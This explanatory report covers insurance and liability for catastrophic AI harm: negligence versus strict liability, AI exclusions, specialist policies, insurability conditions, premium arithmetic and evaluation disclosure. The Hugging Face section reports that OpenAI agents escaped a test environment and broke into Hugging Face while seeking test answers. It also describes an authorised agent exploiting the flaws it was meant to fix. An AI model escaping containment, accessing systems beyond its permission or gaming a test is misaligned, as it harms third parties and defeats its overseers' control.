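# Liability insurance for catastrophic AI harm and the disclosure of evaluation results

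## What is being insured, and against what?

Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer pays damages that the policyholder owes to others. Drivers buy it in case they injure someone, and surgeons buy it in case a patient sues. AI developers have reason to want it too. These are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They are unusual customers because their systems could cause, or help someone to cause, catastrophic AI harm, which means mass casualties or damage in the billions of dollars.

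Losses on that scale have happened without AI. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a cyberattack of 2017, at roughly $10 billion, and the cost of the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, an IT failure with no attacker behind it, at some tens of billions. (Trout works for a start-up in the AI insurance business, which is worth knowing when he argues that insurers can make AI safer.)

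Insurance cannot cover human extinction, because it moves money from people who escaped a loss to people who suffered it, and after extinction nobody is left to pay or be paid. Some lawyers have looked for an indirect way to put a price on that risk. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) mentions one co-author's proposal to let courts award punitive damages after a near miss, meaning a smaller accident closely linked to a disaster too large to insure. This would change what developers owe for the smaller accident without making the larger disaster insurable.

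### From a cyberattack to an insurance claim

Weil and colleagues sort AI harms by cause. A system can perform its task poorly or pursue goals that conflict with its user's, or a user can use it to cause harm. Misuse is the most awkward to insure because the person who did the damage is not the company with the money.

Suppose that a criminal group gains access to a developer's model and has it find weaknesses in a power company's software, write the attack code and run the attack. The grid fails for ten days in winter. Deaths, injuries and wrecked equipment come to $5 billion. Shops and factories whose own property is intact lose another $7 billion in sales. (All figures in this example are hypothetical.)

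The group itself is the obvious defendant, but suing it is nearly pointless. Attackers are often judgment-proof (they have too few assets to pay the damages they could owe), and courts struggle to enforce awards against criminals or foreign governments. So the victims' lawyers look for a defendant who can pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model developer, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the system, and the user as possible defendants. Suppose the victims sue only the model developer.

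A liability insurer pays damages only if its policyholder is legally liable, so if the court finds that the developer owes nothing, the insurer pays none, however severe the blackout. Even a developer that loses may owe much less than the total harm. In the 2026 law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan points out that American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. The shops and factories may therefore recover none of their $7 billion in losses. The court awards the other victims $5 billion.

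The developer's policy has a limit of $500 million, which is the most the insurer will pay. The insurer pays the full $500 million, bearing $100 million itself and collecting the other $400 million through reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for their own losses. The developer must pay the remaining $4.5 billion. If it has $3 billion in assets, it is judgment-proof and goes bankrupt with $1.5 billion unpaid. The victims then receive $3.5 billion for $12 billion of harm.

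The victims could have received less, because many policies contain exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from the cover. If the policy had excluded cyberattacks, the insurer would have paid nothing and the victims would have shared the developer's $3 billion. High limits are also hard to get. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for the lawsuits they face, which are over harms far smaller than a blackout of this kind.

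### What the insurer charges

Long before the attack, the insurer had to decide whether to sell the policy, at what price and on what terms. Insurers call this process underwriting. An underwriter might ask how the developer screens its customers, then agree to a limit of $500 million but refuse one of $1 billion.

The premium, which is the price the developer pays, starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If the underwriter thinks that an attack like this has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would use up the whole $500 million limit, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. The premium has to be higher than that because the insurer must pay its staff and keep capital in reserve for a year in which it owes $500 million at once. It may also add something for its own uncertainty, and might charge $3 million in total.

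Suppose the true chance is 1 in 100. The expected loss is then $5 million, and the insurer loses $2 million a year on average. A car insurer would notice an error of that size from its claims within months, but an insurer of rare disasters could go on making it for decades.

The developer may have a fair idea which figure is closer to the truth. If its engineers have watched the model break into simulated power networks, a $3 million premium looks cheap. A rival with a weaker model finds the same premium too high and goes uninsured. This is adverse selection, in which buyers who know they are riskier than the insurer thinks buy more cover, and safer buyers leave as the price rises.

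Insurance can also create moral hazard, where the policyholder takes less care because someone else will pay for the loss. For example, a newly insured developer might stop paying staff to watch for suspicious accounts at night. Trout accepts this danger but argues that developers' reasons to take care are weak even without insurance. They are racing for a market that could be worth trillions, and competitors get much of the benefit of any safety research that one company pays for.

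Judgment-proofness further weakens a developer's reasons to prevent or insure against a catastrophe. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, observed that a company's solvency limits its liability in practice, whatever the law says. A developer with $3 billion loses the same $3 billion whether the court awards $5 billion or $50 billion, so it has little financial reason to guard against the larger disaster. It also has little reason to buy cover beyond its own assets, since that would mostly benefit the victims. An insurer with its own capital at stake, by contrast, has a reason to send inspectors. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, to whom Trout was replying, think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that lead companies to reduce risk.

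### Negligence or strict liability

The example with the $5 billion award assumed that the developer was liable. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists what courts consider: the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. An article in Lawfare explains that courts also treat a breach of industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took all due care, as when a company blasting rock with dynamite damages a neighbour's roof. In the blackout case, families suing in negligence would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken but did not. Under strict liability they would not have to do this, but they would still have to show that the model caused the blackout.

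Which rule a court would choose is unsettled. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. There are two main routes to something stricter, and both have obstacles:

- Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products, in some cases without proof of fault. No state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product at all or a service, and a model that a developer uses only inside the company, or that thieves steal, may fall outside the rule in any case.
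- The dynamite rule covers "abnormally dangerous activities". Courts have generally refused to apply it to the people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to the people who use them. Under one influential statement of the rule it also cannot apply to an activity in common use, so the argument gets harder to make as more companies build models with the same abilities.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Weil and colleagues also think it's unlikely, but they warn developers against ruling it out, particularly if AI agents start to cause serious harm for which the other rules provide no remedy.

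Liability for negligence is also uncertain. Ramakrishnan thinks developers should bear some liability for foreseeably enabling other people's misuse, but says it is unclear how much. Weil and colleagues note that preventing misuse remains a largely unsolved technical problem, so a plaintiff may struggle to name a precaution that would have worked. For the blackout, one court could plausibly award $5 billion and another could award nothing. The insurer has to price this legal uncertainty as well as the uncertainty about the technology.

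Current lawsuits will only slowly clarify what is being insured and against what. Axios counts a dozen against OpenAI, with allegations such as wrongful death and mental distress, which are very different from a catastrophe such as a power grid failure. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, notes that the United States has no single federal standard for harmful uses of AI, and she expects courts in different jurisdictions to diverge. In England, a group of legal experts has drafted a statement on liability for AI harms, but Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* says that it does not bind the courts.

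Legislators could settle the matter by statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would let victims bring strict liability claims against frontier developers, in addition to the claims they already have. Weil and colleagues favour strict liability for some AI harms because reasonable care is unlikely to be enough against risks that nobody yet knows how to control. Ramakrishnan objects that developers would then pay for all the harm of a technology while other people enjoy much of the benefit. Such a developer might block its model from finding flaws in computer code because attackers want that ability, even though defenders need it too.

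The choice of liability rule also affects where insurers direct their effort. Trout reports that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This lowers the chance of paying damages but doesn't help prevent the next attack. He argues that without a fault requirement, insurers would concentrate on the technology and on preventing harm.

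### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. For the blackout scenario, testers might place a model in a simulated company network and count how often it reaches the protected machines without human help. Developers run these tests on their own models. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and outside evaluators such as METR, an American non-profit, also run them. According to Ramakrishnan, most published evaluation work concerns cybersecurity, biological risks and the ability of models to act on their own.

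An insurer might want the results because it has little other evidence. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. Trout thinks that people exaggerate this problem, since every new risk starts without a loss history and AI is easier to test than most. Testers can attack a live AI system at modest cost, which nobody could do with a working nuclear power station. Weil and colleagues expect that insurers would have to invest in evaluations themselves if the law required developers to carry cover. In the example, a test result might lead an underwriter to raise the estimate from 1 in 1,000 towards 1 in 100. The underwriter could not derive either number from the test alone, because the risk depends not only on the model's ability to attack a power grid but also on who can get access to the model and on the developer's safeguards, the measures that stop people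 from using its dangerous capabilities, such as refusals and monitoring.

The developer may prefer to keep the result to itself, because a report dated a month before release showing that the model could bring down a power grid would be strong evidence for the families in a negligence case. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, even though society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. A developer that tests its model and doesn't disclose the results also creates the conditions for adverse selection, because it knows something about its risk that its insurer does not.

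Disclosure would close that gap, but an insurer that sees an alarming result may raise the premium beyond what the developer will pay, or refuse to sell cover at all. A developer that expects this may decide not to run the test. The two questions are therefore whether insurers can cover catastrophic AI harm at all, and whether requiring developers to disclose their evaluation results would make the market for that cover work better or worse.

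## What cover can AI developers buy today?

AI developers hold mostly the same policies as other large technology companies. Insurers wrote most of these policies before AI systems could break into a network on their own, and many are now deciding whether to cover AI losses explicitly or exclude them. A smaller group of insurers sells policies designed for AI, but their limits are far below the cost of a catastrophe.

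### The ordinary policies

General liability insurance pays when someone outside the company suffers bodily injury or property damage. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. In the blackout example, the developer would claim under this policy first for the deaths and the wrecked equipment. But these policies often exclude cyber incidents, data losses and professional services. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that insurers may apply these older exclusions to AI claims. A guide in the National Law Review adds that an insurer might deny that there was an "occurrence" (roughly, an accident) because the company deployed its AI on purpose.

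Technology errors and omissions insurance, or tech E&O, pays for customers' financial losses when a product or service fails. These policies commonly exclude bodily injury and property damage, which made up the whole $5 billion award in the example. They suit the lost sales better, but the developer may not owe that money.

Cyber insurance mostly pays a company's own costs after an attack on its systems, such as recovery work and lost income, along with some claims from people whose data leaked. It is not mainly meant to cover attacks that the company's model carries out on others. The market is also small compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. According to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, Munich Re put it at nearly $15 billion worldwide in 2025, not much more than the $12 billion of harm in the single hypothetical blackout.

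Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) covers executives whom shareholders or regulators accuse of mismanaging the company or misleading investors. It could pay for a shareholder lawsuit after a disaster, but it isn't designed to compensate the people who were hurt, and it also commonly excludes bodily injury and property damage. The venture capitalist David Sacks has suggested that insurers might sometimes use a company's internal safety reports to refuse this cover.

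Some causes of loss are missing from nearly all of these policies:

- General liability policies normally exclude war. Cyber insurers also widely exclude attacks backed by a state, following bulletins from the Lloyd's of London insurance market in 2022 and 2024, as the law firm Stewarts explains in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). If the criminals behind the blackout turned out to work for a foreign government, the power company could lose its own cyber cover.
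- Insurers routinely exclude nuclear harm from ordinary liability policies. A developer whose model helped someone sabotage a reactor could therefore have no cover for the radiation damage.
- Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of infrastructure that the policyholder does not control, such as the power grid or the telephone network. Insurers wrote these clauses with companies that lose power in mind. Whether a clause also applies to a developer that allegedly helped cause the outage would depend on its wording.

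### "Silent" cover

Few of these policies mention AI. Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times in October 2026.

Silent cover can be valuable to a policyholder because courts tend to read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. Insurers dislike it because they may owe money for a risk they never priced. The same problem arose after the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, when some companies claimed for cyber losses under policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's then required property insurers to state explicitly whether they covered cyber losses (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*).

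General liability insurers now have standard wording for excluding AI. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts policy forms that much of the American industry uses, made three optional exclusions available from January 2026. The widest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images and code. CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

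The words "arising out of" mean that AI need not be the only cause of the harm. In the blackout, the criminals chose the target and the power company may have neglected its software updates, but the model wrote the attack code. A developer with CG 40 47 in its policy would probably lose its general liability cover for the deaths and the wrecked equipment.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and similar policies, which may reach any claim involving the use, deployment or development of AI. This would leave a serious gap in an ordinary business's cover, and would leave very little cover for a company whose whole business is developing AI.

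### Having the exclusion and using it

An American insurer usually has to file a new form with state regulators before using it, so a filing to exclude AI risks does not show that the insurer has stopped covering them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG told regulators in Illinois that claims over generative AI were likely to increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Almost a year later, an AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company, like many insurers, adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. According to the newspaper, AIG and Chubb have the option to use the exclusions in future.

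The number of insurers with that option has grown quickly. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. In mid-2025 there were none. One insurer that files one form in 49 states can generate 49 records, so these figures don't measure the number of insurers. They don't measure the number of customers who have lost cover either, because "in force" means that the insurer may use the form.

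Some insurers have gone further. Hamilton Insurance Group, for example, has used wording that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse. But Bloomberg Law, which cites the same 2,369 filings, still describes the rollout of AI exclusions as limited. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had already described a "retreat" by insurers in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* in September 2026. For general liability, the evidence so far mostly shows insurers preparing to withdraw cover for AI.

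Most cyber insurers, by contrast, are clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to Reuters, which spoke to eight executives in August 2026. QBE said that it treats AI as amplifying known cyber risks. However, some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which a single AI model causes losses at many organisations at once, which would matter for catastrophic harm.

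Insurers that want to exclude AI now face opposition from Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage arm, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer imposes such an exclusion. Brokers represent buyers, so the position is unsurprising, but Marsh places enough business for insurers to take the threat seriously. The threat will probably help a supermarket with a chatbot more than it helps OpenAI, because the supermarket has many other insurers to choose from. Studer also accepts in his letter that autonomous AI agents create "genuinely novel exposures" that the industry still has to work out how to manage, and Verisk is considering further optional exclusions for such agents.

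### Policies made for AI

Insurers call cover "affirmative" when the policy expressly includes a risk, and more affirmative AI cover becomes available every few months. Munich Re has sold a policy for errors by AI models since 2018, with limits that now reach $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, also advertises $50 million of liability cover, tied to an audit of the customer's AI system. Armilla, another specialist, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. More recently, the insurer CFC added express AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

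Most of these products are for companies that use AI or build applications with it, and they cover fairly ordinary losses. Munich Re's policy backs a policyholder's guarantee to its customers about how well a model will perform. That is useful to a company selling fraud-detection software, but has little to do with harm such as a blackout. Cowbell's new policy, on sale from January 2027, covers claims for bodily injury and property damage when an AI agent exceeds its authority, but it is for small and medium-sized businesses, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

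The wording of a policy can also leave catastrophic harm uncovered. Bloomberg Law found AI policies that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, which would be little help if the model acted outside that purpose. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Read literally, this exclusion could apply to every frontier model, since Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control what their models do.

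Large companies can combine policies from several insurers, so one developer can hold more than $50 million of cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that another person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only 6% of the $5 billion blackout award.

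George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers want to buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but he told the Wall Street Journal that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Lewin-Smith has a product to sell, but buyers and brokers agree with him. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could manage a single $400 million loss but not thousands of linked claims from one provider's error.

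*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, also describes a scenario from AIUC and Aon in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The scenario is not a forecast, and both companies earn money when people worry about AI losses. Covering losses of that size would take 2,000 policies of $50 million each.

### Mapping what is covered

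Leung and colleagues conducted the most systematic survey of which AI losses insurers say they cover. They listed 26 insurance products and exclusions, and 55 threats drawn largely from catalogues that computer security specialists use. The threats include hallucination, where a model presents something false as fact, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Three people independently examined each of the 1,430 combinations and assigned it one of four codes. They used AI models to help find and compare sources, but not to assign codes. When discussion didn't settle a disagreement, they chose the more cautious code.

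| Code | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not applicable, or too little public evidence | 969 | – |

Leung and colleagues describe the 52.7% as an upper bound. They rarely had access to the actual contracts, so if an insurer's website said that a policy covers hallucination, they coded it as covered. They expect that a study of real policy wording would find much less cover.

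Caution is also needed because 14 of the 26 products were on the list for offering AI cover, which pushes the share up. The study gives every combination equal weight, regardless of the policy's limit or number of customers. Its count for Verisk's exclusions is deliberately low, at three threats, because it includes only those the published wording clearly captured. The phrase "arising out of" could reach many more. The count for W. R. Berkley's exclusion is 39.

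The study found several insurers willing to cover each of hallucination, copyright infringement and model drift (a model's gradual decline as the world changes from what was in its training data). These losses tend to hit one company at a time and to be small enough for a $25 million policy to cover. None of the study's eight groups of threats concerns mass casualties. The closest to a catastrophe is "foundation model concentration", in which one developer's model fails and thousands of businesses that depend on it make claims at the same time. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined loss.

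### Who would pay for the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to a test, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Hugging Face contained the breach, and Reuters said this and similar incidents at other labs had caused no reported damage, so the attack doesn't show whether insurers would pay. Stewarts has used it to work out whose insurance policy would have applied if the damage had been serious.

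Hugging Face would be in the better position. A typical cyber policy applies to unauthorised access or malicious code whether the intruder is a person or a program. It could pay for investigating the attack, restoring data and replacing lost income, and perhaps for claims from Hugging Face's own users. Businesses that depend on the platform would need cover for interruptions at their suppliers, unless the agents had attacked them too.

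OpenAI would find it harder to claim on its insurance. Its policies are not public, but a typical cyber policy would not automatically cover an attack on somebody else. It might if it includes "system failure" and the escape meets the policy's definition of that term, which is difficult to argue when the agents did their damage outside OpenAI's systems.

A tech E&O policy generally covers only claims that arise from a wrongful act. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI did something wrong, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain its agents. Proving that the agents "went rogue" would not be enough. The evidence that makes OpenAI liable may therefore also bring the claim within its cover.

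General liability insurance might cover a claim from someone who has no contract with the developer, depending on the legal basis of the claim. But it would fit this case badly, because standard American policies do not count damage to electronic data as property damage. It would be much more relevant if the agents had broken into a hospital and patients had died, which is also when CG 40 47 would matter most.

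Many policies exclude harm the policyholder causes on purpose. The agents' attack looked deliberate, but nobody at OpenAI had authorised it. Stewarts argues that insurers should not treat an agent's conduct as the company's intention, since intention is a human state of mind. No court has yet settled the point. An insurer could instead look at what people at the company told the agents to do and how closely they supervised them.

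The amount the insurer pays would then depend on how many events the damage counts as. Suppose a policy pays up to $50 million per event, after the policyholder has paid the first $1 million of each, and agents do $500,000 of damage at each of 40 companies. If that is one event, the insurer pays $19 million of the $20 million. If it is 40 events, each loss is below $1 million and the insurer pays nothing. With $10 million of damage at each company, the insurer would pay $50 million for one event but $360 million for 40, unless the policy also caps the total for the year. Policies written for human burglars and hackers give little guidance on how to count thousands of actions by a large group of agents.

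Reuters describes an even harder case, in which a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws and the agent exploits one of them, exposing private data. The company's cyber insurer could dispute whether this was a security breach, because there was no outside attacker and the agent had permission to be in the network.

### Paying out of their own pockets

Developers carry the risk themselves when they cannot buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was considering "self-insurance", which means setting aside money for its own losses, from investor funds that then stood at roughly $60 billion. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had also discussed a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can keep money apart for claims and buy reinsurance, but without reinsurance the losses stay with the owner. *OpenAI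 and Anthropic could use investor funds*, published by The Decoder, noted that Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement.

A developer that self-insures also goes without an outsider's assessment of its risk. The Wall Street Journal reports that insurers sell policies to the major developers partly to reassure investors and regulators. Even a small policy shows that an insurer with its own money at stake has examined the risk and accepted part of it.

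In the prospectus for its planned share sale, published in October 2026, Anthropic warns investors that its insurance may not be sufficient, whether the harm comes from misuse or from the models' own behaviour. For a catastrophic incident, it says that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Companies have good legal reasons to make their risk warnings sound as bad as possible, so this is weaker evidence than a record of insurers turning Anthropic down, but it agrees with what Aon, Marsh and Testudo say. OpenAI has published no equivalent account because it has filed only a confidential draft and does not plan to list its shares in 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

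Anthropic now has far more money than any policy on offer would pay out. At the end of June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It could pay the $5 billion blackout award in full, which the developer with $3 billion in the earlier example could not, and could just about pay for the whole $100 billion scenario. But Anthropic did not raise this money to compensate victims, and it has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If a catastrophe bankrupted the company, its cloud providers would probably compete with the victims for what was left.

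## Does catastrophic AI risk meet the conditions for insurance?

The low limits on AI policies could mean that insurers are slow to enter a new market, as they were with cyberattacks, or that catastrophic AI harm is a risk they cannot sensibly cover. The industry usually judges whether a risk is insurable by nine conditions that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The more of them a risk meets, the easier it is to insure. No set number is required, and much depends on how much risk an insurer is willing to take, as Trout notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

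### Berliner's nine conditions

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the list to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives. The middle column of the table summarises their assessment. The right-hand column applies the same conditions to a catastrophe for which a developer is liable, such as the blackout.

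| Condition | Generative AI (Jia and colleagues) | Catastrophic AI liability |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are random, and insurers can estimate how often they occur | Hard to judge, because companies lack good ways to validate the systems | Harder still, because attackers choose when and how to strike |
| An insurer can survive the largest possible loss | Failures in health care or finance could cause very large losses | The harm could exceed the capital of any single insurer |
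| The average loss is moderate | Fines and misinformation could make it high | Most losses would use up the whole limit |
| Losses are frequent enough to learn from | Not yet, but probably in the medium term | Probably never |
| The buyer does not know much more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check how businesses manage the risk | Developers hold test results that insurers may not see |
| The premium covers the insurer's costs, and buyers can afford it | Small businesses may not be able to pay | Large developers can pay but may not want to |
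| Buyers find the limits acceptable | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | Limits are a small fraction of the possible harm |
| The cover is consistent with public policy | Cover for harmful or biased content may be unacceptable | Governments want victims to receive money, but not at the price of more carelessness |
| The law permits the cover and is clear enough to define it | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing | Courts have not settled when a developer must pay |

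Jia and colleagues gave their worst ratings only to conditions in the first five rows, which are the actuarial ones. CSIS counts three conditions that generative AI fails outright and five that it strains, leaving one that it meets without much trouble. These are judgements, and Jia and colleagues accept that other people might rate some conditions differently.

CSIS considers the gap in knowledge between buyers and insurers the most fundamental failure, because the others become easier to repair once insurers know what they are covering. That is plausible for a company with a faulty chatbot but less convincing for a catastrophe, because even an insurer that knew everything the developer knew would still need billions of dollars to pay the claim.

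Jia and colleagues focus mainly on businesses that use generative AI. They draw on a survey of 600 people involved in buying company insurance in six countries. The respondents' biggest worries were cybersecurity and liability to customers and suppliers. Jia and colleagues are fairly hopeful about insuring such losses. They expect claims to become frequent enough for insurers to learn from, and they compare the market with early cyber insurance, which began in the late 1990s with narrow cover and very low limits.

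The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, go further. They predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and they also reason from cyber insurance, which they describe as a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. (That is hard to square with Munich Re's estimate of nearly $15 billion for the whole world.)

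Cyber insurance is a poor precedent for insuring catastrophes because it grew partly by leaving them out. Besides excluding state-backed attacks and infrastructure failures, many cyber insurers strictly limit how much cover they sell, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Insurers can learn from many small claims about chatbots, but they can't plan to learn about blackouts in the same way.

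### Four separate obstacles

Catastrophic AI liability is hard to insure for four reasons: there is no record of past losses, one event can strike many policyholders at once, the largest possible loss exceeds insurers' capital, and the law is unsettled. Solving one does little to solve the others.

Waiting will not produce a useful loss record soon. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without one. If the true chance is 0.1% a year, the chance of 20 years without one is 98%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore give an insurer little evidence about which figure is right, although the expected loss is ten times higher at 1% than at 0.1%. The models will also have changed a great deal in that time.

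Insurers entering a new market often sell small policies and wait for claims. Trout explains that they can't do this with catastrophes, so they usually leave the market. They can instead model the causes of a loss. For the blackout, an insurer would estimate how easily criminals could access the model, how often an attack would succeed and how much the damage would cost. Insurers already build such models for hurricanes and pandemics, and Jia and colleagues recommend simulations for AI. But there is little evidence to base these simulations on. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that public knowledge of AI harms comes from a small, unrepresentative set of incidents, mainly those that companies could not hide.

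Losses that strike many policyholders at once would remain a problem even if insurers had a good estimate of the probability. Insurers normally spread their policies across regions and industries so that one hurricane cannot hit all of their customers. This is harder with AI because many businesses depend on the same few models. The developer's insurer could also have to pay twice for the blackout, once for the damages the developer owes and again for frozen pipes in buildings it insures.

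Insuring several developers spreads the risk less than it might seem. If one company's model can attack a power grid, its rivals' models may soon be able to do the same, and criminals can try them all.

The size of the largest loss would be a problem even with only one policyholder. Trout puts the surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which is roughly what they own beyond what they expect to owe, at about $1.1 trillion. That money supports their policies on houses, cars and factories. The $100 billion scenario from AIUC and Aon would use up about 9% of it. The industry could survive that, but no single insurer can draw on the whole industry's capital. Regulators also step in when an insurer's capital falls too low, so managers can lose control of the business even if a loss leaves it solvent.

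Unsettled liability law directly affects the price of insurance. Suppose the chance of a blackout is 2% a year and courts would hold the developer liable half the time. The insurer then has a 1% chance each year of having to pay a claim. A new strict liability statute could raise that chance to nearly 2% even if the technology stayed the same.

The American market for liability insurance virtually collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s, and Trout says one lesson from research on the collapse is that insurers need the law to change slowly and predictably. Asbestos was especially costly for insurers because workers who breathed it in during the 1950s and 1960s brought huge lawsuits decades later, and policies from those years covered the harm regardless of when the claim arrived. An insurer can avoid this by covering only claims made during the policy period. But if thieves stole a model in 2027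 and used it in 2031, a 2027 policy of that kind would pay nothing.

Lawmakers have not removed the uncertainty. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive and that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that California's 2025 AI transparency law requires large developers to report on their risks and safeguards but does not focus on who pays for harm.

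In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld reports that many scholars favour strict liability because AI decisions are too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect. He thinks they reach this conclusion too easily because they don't fully consider the effects of expanding liability. Too little liability would also be a problem for insurers, since a developer that will never have to pay damages has nothing to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work as a policy tool without liability.

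### What a $2 billion policy would cost

Suppose an insurer sells one developer a policy with a $2 billion limit, and each year there is a 1% chance of a loss that uses up the whole limit. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so the insurer could charge 1% of the limit if it had no other costs. That price would be within the range that Trout gives as typical for tech E&O insurance, which is 0.3% to 3% of the limit.

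But the insurer must be able to pay $2 billion in the year of the catastrophe. If it cannot pool this risk with others, it has to hold the whole $2 billion. The investors who supply the money could lose all of it, so they expect a return. If they want 8% a year, the capital costs $160 million a year. The premium is therefore at least $180 million, or 9% of the limit, before staff costs.

The table shows the effect of changing the chance of a loss. For comparison, the last column gives the total premium for 100 policies of $20 million each, also $2 billion in total, covering risks unrelated to one another. The insurer of these policies holds enough capital to pay all claims in at least 999 years out of 1,000.

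| Yearly chance of a full loss | Expected loss | Minimum premium for one $2 billion policy | Minimum total premium for 100 unrelated $20 million policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2 million | $162 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $20 million | $180 million | $28 million |
| 5% | $100 million | $260 million | $121 million |

The premium for the single large policy depends much more on capital than on the estimated chance of disaster. A fiftyfold increase in that chance raises the premium by only 60%. If one underwriter put the chance at 0.1% and another at 1%, their quotes would differ by about 11%.

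With pooling, the insurer needs only $100 million of capital instead of $2 billion, because at a 1% chance of loss per policy, it is very rare for more than five of the 100 small policies to have losses in the same year. The insurer's costs then depend mostly on how many claims it expects, so the premium at a 5% chance of loss is more than 20 times the premium at 0.1%.

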